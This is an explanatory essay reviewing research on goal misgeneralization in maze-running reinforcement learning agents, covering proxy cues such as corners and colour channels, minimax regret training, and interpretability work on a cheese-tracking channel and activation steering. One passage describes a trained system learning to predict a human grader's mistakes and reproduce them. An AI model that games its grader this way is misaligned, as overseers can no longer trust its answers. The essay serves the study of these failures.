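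The dish game also shows that a cue's prominence matters. The mouse's input is a stack of grids, and the main experiments marked the dish's position on six of them but the cheese's on only one. When the dish was also marked on just one grid, all the methods were fairly resistant to the proxy, even with few distinguishing levels. Marking the dish on more grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went to the dish, although the reward was the same. The 1% in the table therefore applies only to the six-grid dish.

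The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a different one, again alone in its maze. They then tested all 108 agents, from both stages, in mazes with two objects. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features.

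A mouse that spends most of its training on yellow cheese in the corner, and meets other cheese only towards the end, might keep some of its attachment to yellow things or to the corner. Brown and Young's results suggest this but don't test it, because they changed which object earned reward instead of adding levels that separated two possible goals.

### Cheese that always looks the same

The minimax guarantee covers only differences that can show up in some available level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include levels that reveal such a difference once the adversary finds them, and that the reward in those levels is correct. In their corner game, the mouse's input is three grids, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The cheese is a single mark on the third grid that looks the same in every level, and reaching it always earns the reward.

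In this game, exactly the same policies are optimal for "get the cheese" and "get to the mark on the third grid", so the adversary cannot use any level to separate the two goals. The experiments show that the mice stopped relying on the corner, a cue of position, and started relying on the mark, a cue of appearance.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result of this kind. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every set of conditions used in training. If the goals would lead to very different results under other conditions, and the training method may produce any agent that is fully capable in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. A stronger adversary does not help, because the levels themselves are ambiguous.

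A programmer could add levels with blue cubes of cheese. The mouse would then have to use more than one cue, which would bring it closer to a concept of cheese, but those levels would settle only whether it sought blue cubes as well as yellow wedges. Other levels could include wax wedges, but if the wax has a visible label, the mouse can learn to avoid wedges with that label, which gives it one more cue. Dretske's bacterium had the same problem, because adding sensors only lengthened the list of things its state might represent.

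Wax that looks exactly like cheese is harder to deal with, and including it can weaken the guarantee for every other level. Suppose a maze contains two identical wedges at equal distances, one cheese and one wax, and the mouse can take only one. A mouse that knew which was which would score 1. Without that knowledge, its best worst-case strategy is to choose at random, which gives an average regret of 0.5. The adversary can always choose these mazes, so a mouse with a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes, which could mean ignoring cheese outside the corner half the time, looks no worse by the minimax standard than one with none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this to their bound, which here would raise a tolerance of 0.02 to 0.52. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how the adversary keeps choosing levels where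 no further improvement is possible once the policy has reached its lowest possible worst-case regret.

The problem also arises when a person decides the reward. Suppose someone trains an AI system to answer "Is this cheese?" and a human grader marks the answers. Whether something is cheese is a latent variable for the grader. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the grader makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system will give the grader's answers, including the wrong ones. Even if the grader makes no mistakes in training, the system may learn to predict the grader instead of learning to identify cheese. Only an imitation good enough to fool the grader would reveal the difference.

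*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) explores whether an agent can avoid pursuing a proxy by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, an option when no training level separates the goals. This could help a mouse that finds its cheese outside the corner for the first time. It is less likely to help with a perfect wax copy, because the copy would look familiar.

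The impossibility result applies only to methods that don't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, a condition that real training rarely meets. Real methods and networks find some solutions more easily than others, as the six copies of the dish showed. If two goals earn the same reward on the training levels, those tendencies determine which one the mouse learns.

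## The agents trained to reach a yellow line

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which they replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line. They put the line in a random place in each maze, so position could not serve as a proxy. Going to the yellow thing and going to the line earned the same reward in every training maze.

Each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line but no yellow line, so the agent had to choose between an object that matched its old goal's colour and one that matched its shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues interpret this as generalising by colour rather than shape. It counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

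Research on image classifiers made this reading plausible. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on pictures in which these cues indicated different labels. Two of the three types of network used colour almost exclusively, agreeing with the shape's label about a third of the time, as expected by chance with three labels. The third type also relied mainly on colour. The ranking of the cues hardly changed across ten random starting points. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks used size instead.

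Their explanation is that colour has a shorter description than shape. Many settings of a network's adjustable numbers fit the training pictures, and far more of them use a simple cue than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses a simple cue.

### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the yellow-line result by training more than 1,000 agents. They first found problems with the original images. A person sees the maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the program shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, that leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In 100 randomly selected levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, each took up one to four coloured pixels. The gem was also a slightly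 different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

The agent may therefore have chosen the gem in many mazes because it could not see the line. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random if it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem first in

½ × (1 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 65%

of mazes. Poor visibility accounts for some of the 89%, but probably not all of it. It may also have affected what the agent learned in training, since an agent that often cannot see its goal has to search for it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it might have learned something like following the left wall.

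They built a simpler maze to remove these problems. It was always five squares by five, with no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and made sure the agent could see their shapes. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to repeat the experiment many times. Like the original agent, the first one they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

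### A hundred agents that differ only by chance

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Here the seed determined the network's initial settings and the mazes it trained on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

The researchers measured competence by how many steps the agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. To measure preference, they counted how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent heading straight for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

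Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally competent agents had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, the agents went for the gem, but some became much less competent.

A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because neither a red line nor a green line is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called colour channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. These channels are part of the input, unlike the channels inside a network.

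| What is in the maze | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yellow in this system is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either color.

An agent that reads only the green channel can't see a red line in a maze with a black background, because the line and the background both have a value of 0 in that channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it would go to the gem and appear to prefer colour to shape. If the line were green, the line and the gem would both have a value of 255, so the agent would see two equally bright objects that differ only in shape. With even a slight preference for the shape it trained on, it would go to the line and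 appear to prefer shape to colour. An agent that reads only the red channel would see the red line but not the green one.

A small calculation shows why training doesn't settle which channel an agent uses. Suppose the agent gives each object a score

aR + bG + cB

where R, G and B are the object's three colour values and a, b and c are learned weights. A yellow line scores 255 whenever a + b = 1. An agent with a = 1 and b = 0 therefore does just as well in training as one with a = 0 and b = 1, or one with a half for each. A red line would score 255 with the first agent, 0 with the second and 127.5 with the third.

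This account is better at explaining why the red line loses than why the green line wins. If a and b are both between 0 and 1, no green line can score more than the yellow gem, which always scores 255. An agent that prefers the green line must also be relying on something else. It could be using shape, or have learned to count red against an object. With a = −0.5 and b = 1.5, the yellow gem still scores 255, but the green line scores 382.5. Weights like these might help an agent pick out a yellow line against a reddish background.

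### Black backgrounds and the regression

The mazes had patterned backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results, so they trained 100 new agents on pure black backgrounds. The two lines' results became much more alike. With grey backgrounds, the difference disappeared, but more agents lost competence.

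Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many of the agents trained on black backgrounds preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they were using both the red and green channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, unlike those that preferred the green line. The colours of the walls or the mouse may explain this difference.

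If agents differ mainly in which channel they read, these choices should predict how they choose between the yellow gem and the red line. An agent that reads green should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line, because the red line is invisible to it. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The experimenters had expected a stronger relationship.

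One exception was Agent-8894, named after its random seed. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it could detect only green, it would have missed the red line and gone to the gem. It may have learned to look primarily for lines and secondarily for green.

Another result does not fit the account either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one channel. They expected these agents to behave alike, but when the choice was between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents went for each. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent that had learned the line's shape should choose the yellow line. The experimenters say they cannot explain the split. Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component. In other tests, agents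 trained on the red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls.

### Five hundred and twelve agents

The largest experiment used a white line on a black background. White has a value of 255 in all three channels, so the agents had more ways to find the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seed and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects.

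Most of the unusual agents used colour in unusual ways. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, which suggests that they ignored blue. One did worse than random when both lines were a pure red, green or blue, but was strongly drawn to purple lines. Another was competent in every test and had no colour preference. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent, so an experimenter who trained a few dozen agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

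Random seeds affect image classifiers too. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and Santoro, 2017) tested networks trained on photographs, using pictures modelled on experiments about how children learn words. Like children, the networks tended to group objects by shape rather than colour. But this tendency varied greatly in strength between networks that differed only in their random seed, and it rose and fell during training, even though the networks classified objects about equally well throughout.

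### Twelve objects instead of two

The yellow-line experiments trained agents on only one shape. Brown and Young used 12 objects, combining red, blue and black with a diagonal cross, a plus sign, a ring and a diamond. Their agents learned to reach one object and, in most cases, then learned to reach a second, which was always red or black.

The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts with every pair. The experimenters recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

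To score each agent's preferences, they used the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

so an object with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs picked the right favourite in 89.73% of the rest, leaving out near-ties. Training never required this consistency, because these agents had always met one object at a time.

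On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the walls were also black, so the colour did little to mark the goal.

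Early goals can persist through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to most others. Agents trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more after the second stage, but never valued crosses as much as an agent trained only on the red cross.

### Predicting what an agent will value

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. Their method, latent policy gradients, uses ten numbers to describe an agent, instead of the 4.8 million in its network. These ten numbers are latent variables in the researchers' model, and the agent itself need not contain anything that corresponds to them.

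The model starts by describing each object as a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where w is the list of the agent's ten latent numbers. S is a grid of numbers that is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If there is only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

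p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

With two objects, the probability of reaching the first is e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂ + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training, the model changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first part rewards reaching the goal. The second part is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain to reach the goal. Together they stop the goal's value from rising above 1/τ. Brown and Young's best estimate of τ was 0.698, which gives the goal a value of 1.43 and a probability of about 81%. Any second stage of training starts from the values of w that the first stage produced.

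Finally, they adjusted S, τ and the starting value of w, 57 numbers in all, to make the predictions match the choices of 298 real agents as closely as possible. Some of these agents had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

The next table shows what the fitted model implies for three training histories. For simplicity, every feature starts with a value of zero and each stage continues until the goal's value reaches 1.43.

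| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the cross shape gets about two-thirds of the goal's value. In the second, red gets more than the diamond shape. Both results match what the real agents did. The third row shows why training on one goal can reduce what an agent learns about a later one. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the second stage has to add only 0.83, and some of that goes to red. The value of the diamond hardly changes, because nothing in the second stage trains the agent to value it less. Psychologists call similar effects in animals blocking. The model closely resembles one that Robert Rescorla helped to develop for conditioning in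 1972.

The full model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training did so in 77.3%, which is good evidence that earlier goals matter. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so although order can make a large difference when two goals share a feature, it explains little of the variation overall.

### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

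Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their use of a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that preferred the yellow gem also used convolutional networks.

The size of the objects is probably part of the explanation. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to show the difference between a cross and a ring. In the original yellow-line mazes, an object was often only one or two pixels, and a single pixel has a colour but no shape. Object size cannot explain the results in the simplified maze, where the 64 pixels covered only five squares and the shapes were clearly visible.

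The choice of features matters too. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the strength with which each feature drove an agent's preferences was as follows:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

In an experiment that used only diamonds, red and blue would have been stronger than shape. Brown and Young did not test a diagonal line, but it is half of a diagonal cross, their strongest shape, so one might have expected the yellow-line agents to rely on shape more than they did.

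The background may also affect the comparison. On a black background, a red object and a blue object are visible in different colour channels. On a white background, where every channel is at 255, a coloured object appears as a dark mark in the channels it lacks. Red and blue both lack green, so a red cross and a blue cross look identical in the green channel. An agent that had learned to find the red cross through this channel would also go to the blue one, and would seem to be following shape. Brown and Young's walls were black, so their floors must have been some other colour. If the floors were light, this effect could have favoured shape.

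The studies also differed in network design, training length and use of random seeds. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so any one agent's preferences could be due to chance, although averages over many agents are more reliable. Researchers would have to change these differences one at a time to find out which matters. A simple first test would be to train Brown and Young's agents on a black floor with white walls.

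### Is shape separate from colour inside the network?

Saying that an agent prefers colour to shape assumes that it represents the two separately. Behaviour alone can't show that it does, because the agent might have learned to respond to particular combinations of colour and shape.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for representations of shape inside an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board with nine objects of various shapes, colours and sizes, and has to put each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket is correct. This experiment had two possible rules. Both depended only on shape, and the correct bucket for each shape differed between them. For example, circles belonged in bucket 0 under the first rule and in bucket 1 under the second.

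The agent's only information about the rule was whether the game accepted each move. It often began with a move that fitted one rule, then switched to the other rule if the game rejected that move. Its network did not change during these tests, so it must have used the record of earlier moves to choose its next one.

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and compared the resulting features with the shape and bucket the agent chose. They kept the features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that when the feature was active, the agent had chosen the corresponding shape at least 80% of the time. On average, these features were active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved that shape. The equivalent figure for buckets was 100%, but when any feature selected for a given bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, because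 combining many features also combined their false alarms.

Some features were quite specific. One was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. Another was active when the agent correctly put a square in bucket 2. These features seem to represent a shape together with an action, which is less general than a concept of a circle or a square.

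The agent's input already separated shape from colour, using one symbol for each, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a network that takes pixels as input would separate them. Tan and colleagues did not look for colour features or change any activations to test whether the agent's choices depended on them. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's actions, which favoured features related to behaviour.

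Evidence from image classifiers suggests that colour and shape are harder to separate when the input is pixels. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) tested five networks on images of 50 objects, each in 12 colours. For every object, they measured how similar a network's activations were for each pair of colours, then checked whether the pattern of similarities was the same across objects. If a network represents colour separately from shape, its activations for red and orange should be about as similar on a hat as on a necklace.

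This was nearly true in the early layers of all five networks. In later layers, the pattern depended more and more on the object. The same happened with plain silhouettes and even with bars at different angles. The effect was much weaker in untrained networks, so learning to recognise objects must have caused most of it. It also occurred in a network trained on pictures with randomly altered colours and textures, so the network had not just learned that bananas are yellow.

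Brown and Young's results suggest that combinations of colour and shape matter somewhat to maze-running agents, as they do to classifiers. Adding separate values for colour and shape explained most of each agent's choices. Giving each object its own value fitted the choices better, but some improvement was inevitable because this method uses more than twice as many numbers. "Colour" and "shape" are therefore useful approximate descriptions of what these agents respond to, but the network may not divide objects into quite the same features.

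### What the agents' goal was

Agents trained to reach a yellow line with the same reward, network and training method went to different objects when their random seeds differed, so this training doesn't produce one particular goal. The 89% in the original experiment describes the agents trained there, and a different seed or line colour could have produced a different figure.

An individual agent can still have a definite goal in the behavioural sense used by Langosco and colleagues. Some agents reliably and efficiently went to the green line instead of the yellow gem, and others did the reverse. Before these tests, "it wants yellow things" and "it wants lines" predicted the agents' behaviour equally well. Afterwards, some agents were best described in a way nobody had considered, such as "it goes to things that are bright in the green channel".

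An agent like this does not have a concept of yellow, even if it always picks the yellow gem over the red line, because it would pick a green or white gem just as readily. The coherence of Brown and Young's agents does not show that they had concepts of their goals either. An agent that scored every object by a simple weighted sum of the colours in an image, and always chose the higher score, would also be perfectly coherent.

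The same problem affects the simplest explanation of the mouse's cheese-seeking, which is that it goes to the yellow patch. A mouse that used only the green channel would also run to yellow cheese and yellow wax, and on a black background it would ignore cheese dyed blue. An experimenter would have to offer the mouse something green to tell the two rules apart.

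## The maze network that seeks cheese, examined from inside

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 mice with cheese in regions of different sizes at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues chose the mouse whose region was five squares by five and looked for the parts of its network that control where it moves.

That network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the game. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the network receives an image of the whole maze from above. These images are the same small size as those given to the original yellow-line agents, so the cheese may be only two or three pixels wide. The network has no memory, so the same image always gives the same probabilities of moving up, down, left or right, or staying put.

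### When the mouse goes for the cheese

When the cheese can be anywhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right corner, and in a few mazes reaches neither. Mini and colleagues asked whether anything about a maze predicts what the mouse will do.

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner begin together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right just as often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time in mazes it had not been fitted to, making over a third fewer errors.

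| Distance | Accuracy using only this distance | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The greater any of these distances, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese.

The last row is odd because, for a mouse that had learned only to collect reward quickly, only the length of the route to the cheese would matter. Cheese just behind a wall can be two squares away in a straight line but 20 steps away through the maze. Yet among mazes with equally long routes, the mouse seemed to favour cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby helps to trigger the pursuit.

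This is the least secure of the three effects. The two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.89), so their effects are hard to separate. When Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance from the decision square no longer helped in some versions of the model. They also checked 13 of the 15 mice, including this one. More steps to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner discouraged all 13, but a greater straight-line distance from the decision square discouraged only nine, some of them only slightly.

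The distance between the cheese and the corner has the most effect on whether the mouse goes to the cheese. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese was further from the corner, it did not make a two-square detour.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that different conditions activate different ones. They had expected this from "shard theory", the idea that training builds many small goals, each strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. One could also describe the mouse as having a single goal in which the value of cheese depends on its location. These statistics fit both descriptions, but they rule out a mouse that simply seeks cheese or one that simply seeks the corner.

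### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The stage with 128 channels lies about halfway through the network. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through them and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. If the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved left too. The team found ten more channels that visibly followed the cheese.

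To test what these 11 channels do, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a swap from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if all the walls are different. A swap from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese in its own maze were at that other location.

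*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports an experiment on the channels that appear to track the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, the channels' activations were swapped for those from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the first figure would still be well below 100%, because the best first move is often the same for two different locations. But the second figure would be 0%, so the channels must also carry other information.

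The results were less encouraging on a broader measure, the average change in the mouse's move probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes (see the next table).

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had more effect when the location changed, as expected. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the location stayed the same. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, thought these numbers were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

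The team suggest two reasons. First, they may have picked channels that strongly affect the mouse's moves in general. Swapping channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place, compared with 0.06% for channel 52, which they picked at random. Second, the average treats many tiny changes like a few large ones, even though a large change at a fork matters far more than a slight change in a corridor. Both reasons are plausible, but the 11% at decision squares still needs explaining.

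### Steering with one number

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into that channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 at that stage unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

Steering the mouse by editing activations worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. One of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but nobody had measured this. The mouse also often ignores real cheese in the bottom right, so a false signal may fail there for the same reason.

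To compare methods, the team removed the cheese and calculated how readily the mouse would walk straight to each square. If the shortest route has t steps, and the mouse takes the correct step with probability p₁ at the first square, p₂ at the second and so on, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

The score is a typical probability per step, so long and short routes can be compared. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step route, that difference doubles the chance of walking the route without a wrong step or pause, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

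Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. They are probably right, but some of the shortfall may come from the crudeness of the edit, which put the same number into all 11 channels, whereas real cheese produces a different pattern in each.

### The cheese vector

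Before they found channel 55, the team tried a simpler method. They ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They call the result the cheese vector. It has 32,768 entries, but if the stage had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector would be (1, 1).

They then subtracted this vector at every step of the mouse's run. At the starting square this is the same as removing the cheese, because

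with − (with − without) = without

But they calculated the vector only once, with the mouse at the start. After the mouse moves, adding the vector may not give the activations that the network would have in the same maze without cheese. In the example, activations of (4, 5) later in the run would become (3, 4), but the maze without cheese might produce different values.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead, so disturbance alone does not explain the effect. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

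Grietzer suggested that the vector acts on the network's ability to see cheese in one place. Subtracting it would signal that no cheese is there, while adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there, which makes no difference if the network has already detected it. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found this to be true, with a tolerance of about two squares. With the vector subtracted, the mouse in some mazes acted just as it did when the cheese was missing. It did not in at least one maze, so blindness to cheese is a good approximation but not a full explanation.

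A commenter on the team's original post was more confident that the mouse stops seeing the cheese. The commenter pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the image would obviously erase it, and that subtraction should have the same effect at later stages while the network is still identifying what is in the image. On this view, the stage at which subtraction stops working would show where the network starts to plan its moves.

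The team also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to its extreme top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which suggests that the two attractions are at least partly separate in the network.

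### A motive or a belief

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. Another commenter asked why they did not call it a belief about where the cheese is, since the mouse's idea of the location is the first thing that should change when someone moves the cheese.

One of the researchers replied that "motivation" meant whatever part of the calculation draws the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's location if there is any cheese. By this definition, changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is also changes its motivation. The researcher added that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, so it is unsurprising to find a part that only represents a location. Another reply said that several channels carry the cheese's location, but each seems to make the mouse pursue it under slightly different conditions.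 For example, editing channel 42 had a more local effect than editing channel 55.

The commenter accepted that motives reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, one false belief about an object could lead to almost any behaviour. *High level interpretability* distinguishes two kinds of information. An agent's internal objective has to contain information about the outcome it aims for, and in a complex environment it will probably also need information about the current situation, such as where the cheese is in this maze. Channel 55 could supply the second kind without being the whole objective.

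The evidence mostly favours the commenter. If channel 55 and others like it measured how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding the cheese vector should have made it pursue cheese more eagerly, and it didn't. The mouse can also register cheese and walk away from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output. In one maze, the cheese and the edge of the top right region were equally far from the mouse. The map was bright around the cheese, yet the mouse went in the opposite direction, towards the corner.

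To test whether the mouse was using the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese, Trim and Grayston placed it in the corner with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. Its probability of moving left was less than 10%, and its probability of moving down was about 51%, so it was not using the corner as a stop in that maze. Single mazes like this one, chosen to test an idea, don't show how often the mouse behaves this way.

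"Belief" may still be too strong a word. Ana's belief that there is cheese in the fridge can lead her to open it, skip the shop or warn a friend who can't digest milk. The rats that refused saccharin but kept pressing the saccharin lever could at least use what they knew about saccharin for something. The mouse's location signal has no known use except to attract the mouse. A good test would be to train the same network further to avoid cheese. If channel 55 still marked the cheese while the mouse ran away from it, the location signal would be separate from the motive. If the channel changed sign or disappeared, there would be less reason to think the two are separate.

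### The cheese that nobody repainted

So far, "the channels follow the cheese" has meant that they follow its location, which leaves open whether they follow cheese or only its picture. Neither Mini and colleagues, who moved and removed the cheese, nor Trim and Grayston changed how it looked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Brown and Young, did offer agents objects with new colours and shapes, but their agents had trained on other objects, and they measured which object each agent chose rather than looking for a channel that followed it. Nobody seems to have changed the cheese's appearance in this maze and checked whether channel 55 still follows it.

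Trim and Grayston plotted the colour of every pixel in the network's input and found only four clusters: two shades of brown for the walls and floor, grey for the mouse and yellow for the cheese. The floor varied somewhat in colour, but the cheese appeared to be a single colour throughout. The network therefore can't be following a wedge shape, because that shape is lost in the small image it receives.

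They also looked for where the network picks out the cheese. No single channel in the first layer responded specifically to it, but when they grouped the pixels by their values in all 64 of the layer's channels, the cheese stood out from the walls, paths and corners. A little deeper in the network, some channels clearly picked out the mouse, but none picked out the cheese alone. By the stage that contains channel 55, their grouping method no longer gave clear results.

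Channel 55 might activate at the cheese because it responds to yellow, to a high value in one of the image's three colour channels, or to any small patch that isn't brown or grey. Changing the cheese's colour would distinguish these possibilities. A green patch would help to tell the first two apart, as with the yellow-line agents. A blue patch should activate the channel if it responds to anything unlike the walls, floor and mouse, but not if it responds to yellow. Until someone tries this, we know only that the "cheese channels" follow a few yellow pixels in mazes where nothing else is yellow.

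We can work out the result of the yellow wax test without running it. If a programmer removed the reward but left the picture, the network would receive the same image, so channel 55 would have to respond in the same way. The mouse therefore cannot distinguish real cheese from a perfect copy, whatever researchers find in its channels.

It is not obvious, though, what the mouse would lack without a deeper concept of cheese, since cheese in this game is only a picture and a reward. A mouse that follows the picture is following cheese, if "cheese" means the picture. Even if it means the rewarded square, the mouse uses the picture to find it, and the picture marked that square in every training maze.

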